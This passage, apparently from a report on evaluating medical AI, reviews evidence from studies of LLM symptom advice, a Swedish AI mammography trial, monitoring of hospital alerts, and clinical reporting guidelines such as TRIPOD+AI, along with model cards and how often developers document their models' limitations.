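Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Participants imagined having the symptoms, chose a course of action and named the conditions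 they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

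A relevant condition appeared less often in the models' replies to participants than in their replies to the full scenario, and when it did appear, participants often left it out of their own answers. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the participant added more later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

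The usual substitutes for human participants would not have predicted these results. The models scored over 80% on exam questions about some conditions for which participants using them scored below 20%. When the team replaced the participants with language models, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

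Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since released much more capable models. The researchers accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

The objection is stronger for choosing an action than for naming a condition. The models alone chose the right action only 56.3% of the time on average, so a model with better judgment could give better advice. But they already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, which leaves little room for more medical knowledge to help. Any large improvement in naming conditions would have to come from asking better questions and explaining the answers more clearly. Newer models may well do both. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) proposes testing for such behaviour directly, for instance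 by checking whether a model asks the key questions before it gives advice.

A more recent experiment, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with two versions of an agent designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment. Researchers invited 5,960 American adults to take part through the Google Health app. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe, and more of the people who used the agents said they felt prepared. These results are encouraging, but the study had no group without a chatbot, and people who feel prepared may still make the wrong decision. To find out whether the 2024 result still holds, someone would have to repeat that experiment with current models and real people.

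### Breast screening in Sweden

Some models do well in large randomised trials. In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could safely replace some of this work. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

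Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readings. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

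| | With the software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Earlier reports from the trial found 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

AusDoc's headline is too strong. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with the software, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had designed a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is acceptably close to the old one, and had set the limit at a 20% increase. The whole interval lies below that limit, so the trial succeeded. It showed that radiologists could do much less reading without a large rise in missed cancers, and the higher sensitivity is a further benefit.

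The benefit of that sensitivity to patients is less certain. The published rates imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with the software than without it (338 versus 262), but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may have spared some women more serious illness, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Later screening rounds and death rates could help show which is more common.

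The trial tested one way of dividing work between software and radiologists. It provides no direct evidence about software that reads low-risk mammograms without a radiologist, or about countries where only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

### A good alert that looks worse

When hospital staff act on a model's predictions, they can change the outcomes it predicted. Its accuracy may therefore fall after it goes live even if nothing is wrong. Monitoring accuracy to detect problems works for a weather forecast because the forecast doesn't change the weather.

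Suppose the alert from the first table of 1,000 patients predicts who will need intensive care. In a silent trial, 50 patients need it and the model flags 40 of them. The hospital then switches the alerts on, and early treatment keeps 24 of those 40 out of intensive care.

| | Silent trial | Alerts switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, needed intensive care | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, did not need it | 95 | 119 |
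| Not flagged, needed it | 10 | 10 |
| Not flagged, did not need it | 855 | 855 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 62% |
| PPV | 30% | 12% |
| All patients who needed intensive care | 50 | 26 |

The number of patients who need intensive care has almost halved, but the model's sensitivity and positive predictive value have both fallen sharply. Its predicted risks now look nearly twice as high as they should be. If the treatment had worked for all 40 patients, the measured sensitivity would be zero.

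The same figures could appear if the treatment did nothing. Perhaps only 26 of these patients were ever going to need intensive care, and the model flagged 16 of them because it had become less accurate. The hospital should withdraw the alert in that case but keep it if the treatment worked, and it can't tell which is true from the accuracy figures alone.

Retraining the model on the new data could make matters worse. The records include 24 very ill patients who did not need intensive care, so the new version may learn to give such patients low scores. Staff would then no longer give them early treatment, and they would deteriorate again.

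Monitoring is more reliable for things treatment cannot change. A hospital can track missing inputs, patients without a score, alerts per day and the time staff take to respond. It should also record what treatment followed each alert and how patients fared, since accuracy alone can't show whether the alerts help.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy and continues it for the others. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the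 hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited most.

With made-up numbers, the result might look like this:

| Tumour growth | Patients | Alive at six months, everyone treated | Alive at six months, only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast | 100 | 40 | 20 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the difference in survival between the two groups has grown. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

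van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. They worked out when a change in AUROC indicates harm, in a simplified setting where the hospital used to treat either everyone or nobody and now uses a single yes-or-no feature to decide.

| Earlier practice | New practice | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | Treat patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
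| Treat everyone | Treat only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat nobody | Treat patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

The intensive care alert belongs in the first row if nobody got early treatment before it was introduced, and the radiotherapy model belongs in the last. Real hospitals rarely fit a row exactly, because doctors have usually treated some patients and not others, and other things change at the same time. The table still shows that a higher AUROC after deployment is not always good news.

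Calibration is more informative in this example, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, then for every kind of patient either the treatment did not change or the change did not affect the outcome. A model that stays perfectly calibrated has therefore not improved any patient's outcome through those treatment decisions.

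The direction of the error is a useful clue. Fewer bad outcomes than predicted may mean that the model is helping, and more may mean that it is doing harm. But a mild winter or a new drug can also change the number of bad outcomes, and comparing outcomes before and after a launch has the same problem.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that the best remedy is a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to some randomly chosen doctors or other caregivers and not to the rest. The difference in their patients' average outcomes shows whether using the model helped. Both groups go through the same seasons, so seasonal changes can't explain the difference. Where such a trial is impossible, they suggest smaller clinical studies.

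### Trials for every tool and every update?

Few AI medical devices have had a trial of any kind. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for studies of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

| Devices | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
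| With results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
| With a peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the studies (62%) were observational, often with small groups of similar patients. Lunde blames financial incentives, the difficulty of running trials in several hospitals, and rules that let a company get clearance by comparing its device with an older one.

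These counts probably miss some trials, because Lunde searched only PubMed and the American trial registry. The Thai eye study, for instance, was in Thailand's registry. But even if Lunde had missed nine out of ten trials with patient outcomes, only about 30 of the 1,357 devices would have one. Some devices don't need a trial that counts deaths. Software that measures the size of a heart on a scan may need only a test of its accuracy.

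The main argument against requiring a trial for every tool is that trials take too long. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024, and critics could call their models obsolete by the time the paper was published. A company that updates its software every few months could not finish a trial of one version before releasing the next.

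Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, take this objection seriously and propose faster ways to measure whether generative AI helps the people who use it. They define a system's utility as the change in a person's ability to achieve a goal:

Utility = ability after using the system − ability before

Ability here means several things measured separately, such as the quality of decisions and how well the person does later without help. Researchers would compare people working alone, the AI working alone, and the two together, as Bean and colleagues did. They would then follow users over time and report results for each group of users separately. For example, a programming assistant might help senior engineers but leave junior ones less capable.

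Mondal and Bhardwaj propose three tools to reduce the cost of evaluation. The first is a protocol that an organisation registers before deployment, stating the setting, outcomes, comparison groups, subgroups and timetable. The second is simulated users, which could make it possible to estimate long-term effects in days instead of months. The third is cheap test scores, each calculated only on cases that match a particular kind of user and goal. They also argue that critics should compare the cost of evaluation with the harm it prevents.

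The registered protocol is the most convincing of the three. It adds little to the cost of a launch and prevents an organisation from choosing a flattering outcome afterwards. Simulated users are harder to trust because they predicted real people's performance poorly in the study by Bean and colleagues. Mondal and Bhardwaj call this the sharpest objection to their proposal. They would first calibrate the simulations against data from real deployments, and would never let a simulation alone justify a launch. Somebody would therefore still have to run the slower study first, and a simulation calibrated on one model may be wrong about the next.

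A hospital can also reserve trials for changes in how it treats patients, and use quicker tests for changes in software. If a new version of the mammography software finds the same cancers in stored images and sends about the same share of women to a second radiologist in a silent trial, the MASAI result probably still applies. If the hospital wants radiologists to stop reading low-risk mammograms, it needs new evidence about patients, even if the software hasn't changed.

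## What do clinical reporting guidelines ask for, and are they followed?

A hospital can learn from a published test of a predictive model only if the paper states who the patients were, which threshold the researchers used and whom they left out. Authors often omit these details, so medical researchers have drawn up reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a study must state. The main one for predictive models is TRIPOD+AI, which Collins and colleagues published in April 2024 to replace a 2015 version that focused on models built with conventional statistics.

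### How experts chose the items

The organisers started with 65 candidate items, taken from earlier checklists and from reviews of what published studies had left out. They ran a Delphi survey, in which experts rate items anonymously, see how the group voted, and rate again. In the first round, in spring 2021, 170 people rated each item on a scale from "can be omitted" to "essential for inclusion". Items that at least 70% rated desirable or essential went on to the next round, and the organisers dropped, merged or reworded the rest.

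Two hundred people rated the resulting 59 items in the second round. In July 2022, 28 people met online to discuss 17 items that were new, reworded or still in dispute, with one minute to vote on each. The final checklist has 27 items, some with several parts, for a total of 52 parts.

This process records what experts think is worth reporting, but it can't show whether a paper that follows the list is more useful to a hospital. The experts came from a narrow range of places and jobs. In the second round, 179 of the 200 were from Europe or North America and one was from Africa, and only three gave patient representation as a field of work. An item on involving patients in the research got 69% support, just under the threshold, but the organisers kept it for the meeting and it is now item 19.

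### The items that concern a model's limits

Item 23a asks authors to "report model performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for any key subgroups". For the sepsis alert at Tufts, that means giving the lower AUROC in patients over 69 next to the overall figure. But authors decide which subgroups are "key", so a team can comply without mentioning the group in which its model does worst.

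On fairness, item 14 reads: "Describe any approaches that were used to address model fairness and their rationale". A team that used a method for making error rates more equal would describe it here, but a team that did nothing about fairness would have little to write. Under other, more demanding items, authors should describe known health inequalities between groups, explain why they chose the outcome, and say whether they assessed it in the same way in every group. Developers who had to justify their outcome in print might have reconsidered using the cost of care as a measure of illness.

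Two items cover variation between sites. Authors should explain whether and how they measured differences between hospitals or countries and, under item 23b, report the results "if examined". A team can therefore test a model in four hospitals, publish a single average, and still satisfy 23b.

Item 16 covers differences between the data used to build the model and the data used to test it, including differences in setting, entry criteria, outcome and predictors. Item 20c adds a comparison of the actual figures. In the pneumonia study, this comparison would show readers how much rarer pneumonia was in Indiana than at Mount Sinai, so they could expect a much lower PPV in Indiana.

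Item 26 requires authors to discuss a study's limitations and "their effects on any biases, statistical uncertainty, and generalisability". The usability items require authors to explain how staff should handle missing or poor-quality inputs, and how much expertise staff need. In the Thai eye clinics, that would have meant a plan for blurred photographs. But these items apply only to papers that develop a model, so a hospital that tests someone else's model can skip them.

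A paper could follow all of this without having a statement like the one about dialysis patients near the start of this report. The checklist's 52 parts do not include naming the patients for whom staff should not rely on the model, or saying what staff should do instead. Collins and colleagues describe the checklist as a minimum, and authors can add both.

### Guidelines for other kinds of study

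TRIPOD+AI covers building a model and measuring its performance. Other guidelines cover other kinds of study.

| Study | Guideline | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a diagnostic test | STARD-AI (2025) | Where the data came from, how people labelled it, results on outside data |
| First use by clinicians | DECIDE-AI (2022) | Safety, and how people work with the system |
| Randomised trial | CONSORT-AI (2020) | How the system fits into care, and an analysis of its errors |
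| Any study of a text-based language model | TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Prompts, model settings and other details specific to language models |

Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, set out the minimum that studies should report when they compare a system's answers with a trusted diagnosis. It can be unclear whether a study should follow STARD-AI or TRIPOD+AI. According to *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the plan for STARD-AI, the TRIPOD checklist may better suit a study whose main purpose is to produce a probability for each patient. Software that labels an X-ray "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung" would therefore come under STARD-AI, and a sepsis risk score under TRIPOD+AI. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines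 in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a guide for dental imaging, lists the origin of the data, labelling, external evaluation and fairness among the topics that STARD-AI emphasises.

DECIDE-AI applies when a few clinicians start using a system with real patients, as in the Thai clinics. It has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. Collins and colleagues describe its scope as early clinical evaluation, including safety and human factors (how people use the system).

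CONSORT-AI adds 11 items to the standard checklist for trial reports, according to *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*. Under one of them, authors should report any analysis of the system's errors and how they identified those errors, because a trial measures an average effect, which can hide a few serious mistakes. If they did no such analysis, they should explain why, which makes this item stricter than the "if examined" wording in TRIPOD+AI.

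The experts behind TRIPOD+AI did not consider large language models, which were only becoming popular when they finished the guideline. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* argues that such models need separate guidance because they can answer the same question differently each time and because the test questions may have been in their training data. TRIPOD-LLM deals only with text and does not yet fully cover models that also read images.

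### Judging the method instead of the report

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates PROBAST, the separate tool for assessing risk of bias. It has one part for how a model was built and another for how it was tested, because a model can be built carefully but tested poorly, or the reverse. Both parts cover four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis.

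Several failures from earlier sections would fall into these domains. Covid studies that took X-rays of ill people from one source and of healthy people from another had a problem with their data sources. The first sepsis alert, which used antibiotic orders as an input, had a problem with its predictors. Copying records of premature births before splitting the data is an analysis error.

Assessors answer 16 questions about development and 18 about evaluation, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used the tool. Answers range from "yes" to "no", with "no information" for unreported details. In the evaluation part, a "no" or "probably no" means a high risk of bias in that question's domain. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, another review, rated the overall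 risk as high if even one domain was high-risk.

Under rules like these, many decent studies will get a bad rating. If a study has a 5% chance of failing each of the 18 evaluation questions, independently of the others, it has a 60% chance of failing at least one. A "high risk" rating also doesn't show how large the bias is or whether it makes the model look better or worse, so a reader still has to find out which question the study failed.

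Poor reporting makes the tool less useful. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version, PROBAST, partly because many of the studies it reviewed did not report on leakage, calibration or thresholds. According to the review, the newer version's results would be "dominated by underreporting rather than demonstrated bias".

### What one vendor told hospitals

Most reviews of reporting look at journal papers, but a hospital that buys a model usually reads the vendor's documents. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) examined the documents for 12 widely used Epic models, including the sepsis alert, as they stood in March 2021. They first combined 15 reporting guidelines into a list of 220 distinct items. Only 12 of these items appeared in ten or more of the guidelines,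 and 77 appeared in just one.

The median document contained 39% of the items that applied to it. That figure makes the documents look worse than they were, because no single guideline has all 220 items and some items were near-duplicates, such as 28 different performance measures. Nine of the 12 most common items were in every document. Average adherence to individual guidelines ranged from 18%, for a checklist about maintaining software, to 74%, for a short label aimed at clinicians.

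The pattern of omissions is more informative than the percentage.

| Item | Documents that included it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| How clinicians should use the model | 12 |
| AUROC | 12 |
| PPV | 8 |
| Sensitivity | 5 |
| External validation | 4 |
| Performance by subgroup | 4 |
| Specificity | 1 |
| Calibration plot | 0 |
| Confidence intervals or another measure of uncertainty | 0 |

A hospital could learn from these documents what each model was for, but seldom how it performed at other hospitals or in particular patients. The reviewers found no confidence intervals in the documents, yet Epic's documentation reportedly gave one for the sepsis alert's AUROC. Epic updates these documents from time to time, so people may have read different versions. The scoring also involved judgment, and the four reviewers agreed 76% of the time.

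### What published studies leave out

Reviews from 2025 and 2026 found large gaps in journal papers too. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, examined 53 studies of models that predict how ill a covid patient will become. None adequately justified its sample size, so readers can't tell whether the researchers had planned a test large enough to be informative or had used whatever records they had. The review included only studies with both internal and external validation, so these were among the better-tested covid models.

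About half of the studies in one review of predictive models for sepsis in intensive care did not report calibration, even though doctors might act on the predicted risk itself. The review, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026), covered 75 studies and found calibration in 38, counting even a verbal statement about it. By contrast, 64 included some method for explaining the model's predictions. Only 27 reported an external validation, and three reported a prospective evaluation.

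In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection and Prediction of Sarcopenia*, Solano-Sandi, Gallegos and colleagues (2026) used TRIPOD+AI to score 28 studies of models for sarcopenia, a loss of muscle and strength that mostly affects older people. No study met every item that applied to it, and the best met 42 of 50. Only ten studies assessed calibration and only seven included external validation. Other omissions, such as a missing link to the study's protocol, may do little harm to a hospital that wants to use the model.

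Nearly all of these papers discuss their limitations. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (Salama, Godinich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies of cancer patients. All 28 had a passage on limitations, but only five dealt with variation in the model's performance, and six tested calibration. The other reviews found a similar contrast.

| Studies reviewed | Discussed limitations | Performance by subgroup or site | Calibration |
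|---|---|---|---|
| 53 on covid (Partheniadis and colleagues) | 48 | None of 22 in full | No figure |
| 28 on sexual health in cancer (Salama and colleagues) | 28 | 5 | 6 |
| 28 on sarcopenia (Solano-Sandi and colleagues) | 28 | 1 | 10 |
| 75 on sepsis in intensive care (Mazza and colleagues) | No figure | No figure | 38 |

The covid figure in the third column is for the 22 studies that used machine learning and covers all of item 23a, which also requires confidence intervals.

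The contrast is probably due to effort. An author can write "our sample may not be representative" in a minute, but measuring how performance varies takes extra analysis and enough patients in each group. A discussion of limitations may therefore list only things the authors never examined. A reviewer who checks only that the discussion exists could accept it even if it contains no figure a hospital can use.

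Part of the gap between what the guidelines ask for and what studies report is understandable. A team with data from one hospital cannot compare sites. Some of the 28 sexual-health studies did not involve predictive models in the usual sense. One used software to outline an artery on scans, and another used a chatbot to give patients information. But almost any team with a few hundred patients can compare men with women or older people with younger ones, and only one of the 28 sarcopenia studies reported results by subgroup.

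Studies of language models also leave out information that readers need. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* covers eight studies of chatbots, only one of which cited TRIPOD-LLM. None published its full prompts. The wording of a prompt can change the answer, so readers without the prompts can't repeat these tests or judge how far the results apply. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* reviews 23 studies about kidney disease, few of which addressed fairness, bias or the conditions in which staff would use the model.

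### Why the percentages are hard to compare

Average adherence was 28% for the covid studies that used machine learning, 38% for those that used conventional statistics, and 60% for the sexual-health studies. The samples were small, each came from a single specialty, and the reviewers scored them differently, so these figures are not a reliable basis for comparing the two specialties.

Partheniadis and colleagues gave a study credit for an item only if it included every element. Suppose each item has three elements and authors report each element 70% of the time, independently. A reviewer who gives partial credit would score the paper at about 70%, and one who requires all three elements would score it at about 34%. The two covid figures are not comparable with each other either, because the reviewers used the 2015 checklist for conventional models and the longer TRIPOD+AI for machine learning.

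Reviewers do not agree on what the items mean. Item 12d of TRIPOD+AI is about variation between hospitals or countries, but Solano-Sandi and colleagues label it a comparison between humans and AI. They also treat item 23b as covering subgroups of patients, although its wording refers to sites. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a standard scoring system meant to make results comparable across fields.

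### Too many guidelines?

Researchers have written so many reporting checklists that choosing one takes work. Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, found 27 for AI in healthcare from 2020 to 2025, though they searched only for free articles in English. Their scores for how rigorously the checklists were developed ranged from 18% to 100%. However, the tool they used suits treatment guidelines better than reporting checklists. For example, they criticized TRIPOD+AI for not clearly presenting the options for managing a disease, which a reporting checklist doesn't need to do.

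Klement and El Emam (2023), in *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Modeling Studies*, warn that the "inflation" of reporting guidelines confuses authors and reviewers and makes it hard for journals to set consistent rules. They extracted 37 items from 17 good guidelines, none of which covered all 37. They combined the items into one list, which added another guideline to the existing ones.

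The problem is smaller than the figure of 27 suggests, because many of these guidelines are not alternatives to one another. One covers cost-effectiveness studies, another covers images of skin, and another covers trial protocols. PROBAST+AI is on the list but is not a reporting guideline. Someone testing a sepsis score has two or three to choose from. TRIPOD+AI also replaced its predecessor, so it did not add another option. A journal could remove most of the remaining confusion by naming one guideline for each type of study in its instructions to authors.

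The length of the guidelines is another difficulty. Vinay and colleagues mention it as a possible barrier to using STARD-AI. Lu and colleagues consider 220 items too many for developers to report and users to read, and they want researchers to work out with developers which items people need to decide whether to use a model. By that test, sensitivity at a stated threshold matters far more than most of the 77 items found in only one guideline.

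### Box-ticking and weak studies

Critics also worry that authors will fill in a checklist without improving the paper. This worry seems justified, because passages on limitations are universal but often uninformative, and some checklist items apply only "if examined". However, a properly completed checklist can reveal omissions that are easy to miss in the paper itself. Collins and colleagues recommend that authors give the page on which each item appears and say openly if they cannot address one. An editor can then quickly see, for example, that nobody calculated results by subgroup. This works only if the editor reads the checklist and acts on "not done", for example by requesting the missing analysis.

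A complete report may also make a weak study look sound. The sexual-health studies had the highest average adherence of the reviews above, at 60%, yet Salama and colleagues rated all 28 at high risk of bias because of faults in the analysis. Mazza and colleagues gave the same rating to 45 of their 75 sepsis studies. Reviewers could identify the faults only because authors had described what they did, so these results are not an argument against reporting guidelines. But they do show that a completed checklist should not be treated as a mark of quality, and a hospital should ask for a risk-of-bias assessment as well.

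### Do guidelines improve reports?

Some evidence suggests that guidelines improve reporting. Klement and El Emam cite seven studies in which using a guideline was associated with fuller or better reports. McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, also consider guidelines helpful, especially where researchers know about them. But the association could also arise because careful authors are more likely to use a checklist and might have written a full report without one.

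The covid studies show that publishing a guideline does not ensure that researchers follow it. The original TRIPOD had been available for about five years when the first of these studies appeared, yet the studies using conventional models met only 38% of its requirements on average. Of all 53 studies, 16 said that they had followed TRIPOD, seven included a completed checklist, and only four appeared in journals that recommended it. Partheniadis and colleagues also cite a survey in which about a fifth of leading medical journals mentioned TRIPOD in their instructions. The low scores therefore reflect how well studies followed a guideline that hardly anyone enforced, during a pandemic when authors were in a hurry.

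Direct feedback may work better than a general checklist. After Lu and colleagues released an early version of their review, they discussed it with Epic's data scientists, and the company updated its documents to include confidence intervals and details of how it handled missing data. Epic is one company, and it was also facing public criticism of its sepsis alert at the time. Still, the people who wrote the documents had received a specific list of what was missing, which a general checklist rarely provides.

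These reviews can't show whether TRIPOD+AI has improved reporting. All the covid studies came out before it. Half of the sarcopenia studies appeared in 2025 or 2026, but 14 papers on one condition are too few to show a trend, and the studies may have been planned before the checklist existed. A convincing comparison would apply one scoring system to several hundred papers from before and after April 2024. It would also separate journals that enforce the checklist from those that don't, because reporting might have improved over those years without it.

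## What do machine-learning model reports say about limits?

Machine-learning researchers have developed their own documents for describing models, separately from the medical checklists. Some accompany research papers, and others accompany models that people download or buy. Several have sections for most of what a full statement about dialysis patients would include, but developers often leave them blank.

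### One limit in three documents

Mitchell and colleagues intended a model card to take one or two pages. It has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are the groups, instruments and surroundings that may affect performance. The developer reports results under "quantitative analyses" for each factor separately and then for combinations of factors, such as older women, with confidence intervals where possible.

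Mitchell and colleagues compare reporting results by group with car safety. Engineers introduced crash-test dummies with typically female bodies only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Results by group can also change the advice to users. The errors reported on the smile detector's card differed by age and sex, which led Mitchell and colleagues to suggest not using it for diverse audiences.

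NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has authors complete a 16-question checklist for each paper. One question is whether the paper discusses its limitations. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and briefly justify their answer. The guidelines suggest discussing strong assumptions, the number of datasets used, and conditions that affect performance, such as poor lighting for face recognition. Because authors may fear rejection, the guidelines also say that reviewers will be "specifically instructed to not penalize honesty concerning limitations". This is hard to enforce, because a reviewer who marks a paper down for an admitted limitation can give another reason.

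*What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for predicting the time until an event such as death. Its answer to the checklist question about limitations is "Yes", with a reference to the paper's conclusion, while its answer about error bars is seven sentences long. The short answer follows the rules, since the checklist is mainly an index to the paper, but an editor who reads only the checklist won't learn what the limits are.

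*REFORMS* is a checklist for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on its 32 items, three of which cover leakage. The last item, 8b, is "Contexts in which the authors do not expect the study's findings to hold." Authors may answer with a page number, but that page has to name a context.

The checklist does not cover models that an organisation uses only to make predictions. One reason Kapoor and colleagues give is that such an organisation can often easily check whether its predictions came true. This reason is weak for a hospital alert, because treatment can prevent the predicted outcome.

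The table shows how a developer might enter the limit about dialysis patients in each document.

| Document | Section or item | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Factors | Relevant: dialysis in a clinic, dialysis at home. Tested: dialysis in a clinic only. |
| Model card | Quantitative analyses | Sensitivity 55% (46% to 64%) in dialysis patients, 80% in all patients. |
| Model card | Ethical considerations | A hospital with 20 infected dialysis patients a month should expect about nine missed infections. |
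| Model card | Caveats and recommendations | Order blood tests for these patients on the usual clinical signs, even without an alert. |
| NeurIPS checklist | Limitations | Yes. See Section 5. |
| REFORMS | 8a, evidence of external validity | We tested the model in two hospitals and on nobody who has dialysis at home. |
| REFORMS | 8b | We do not expect a sensitivity of 80% in patients on dialysis. |

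The model card has a place for all five parts of a complete statement. REFORMS has no item for advice to users, but it distinguishes groups where the model is known to do worse (8b) from groups where nobody has tested it (8a).

### What developers write in model cards

Hugging Face is a website where developers share models. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found 74,970 models there in October 2022, of which 32,111 had a model card. They used software to detect which sections each card contained.

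| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

The sections that existed often contained little information. The software found test results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, which would be about 4% of all cards, and the results were mostly averages over a whole test set. It found limits of the data in 30.1% of the limitations sections and limits of the model in 27.2%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections had a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is not for production. Disclaimers may protect the developer, but users can rarely learn from them which cases the model gets wrong.

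These figures are approximate, because the software relied on keywords and automatic sorting by topic. They also predate ChatGPT. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a much smaller check of 100 Hugging Face cards, found a similar pattern. More than 90% described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. Many mentioned limitations, but few described them in depth.

### Models with too many uses to list

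The developer of a general-purpose language model cannot list its intended uses the way the developer of a smile detector can, because people will use the model to summarise discharge letters, mark essays, plan diets and do many things nobody has thought of. The stated intended use is then as broad as "general assistance", and the list of unsuitable uses covers only those the developer foresaw. A hospital that wants the model to summarise discharge letters needs results for that task, which the developer may never have tested.

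Subgroups are also harder to define for a language model. Testers of the infection model can group patients by age or illness. For a language model, each test case is a prompt, and testers might group prompts by language, by who wrote them or by whom the answer describes. Results can still depend on the kind of request.

Vladimirova and colleagues measured this in their test of stereotyped words. The table shows the highest rate among the four groups (Christian and Muslim men and women).

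| Request | Highest rate in any group |
|---|---|
| Describe a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Continue a story | 23% |
| Summarise a workplace incident | 13% |
| Write a personnel memo | 4% |

When the test was repeated with different random seeds, the highest rate ranged only from 9.4% to 12.5%, so the kind of request mattered far more than chance. The test's 3,200 texts covered two religions, two sexes and four jobs, a tiny part of what people might ask the model to write.

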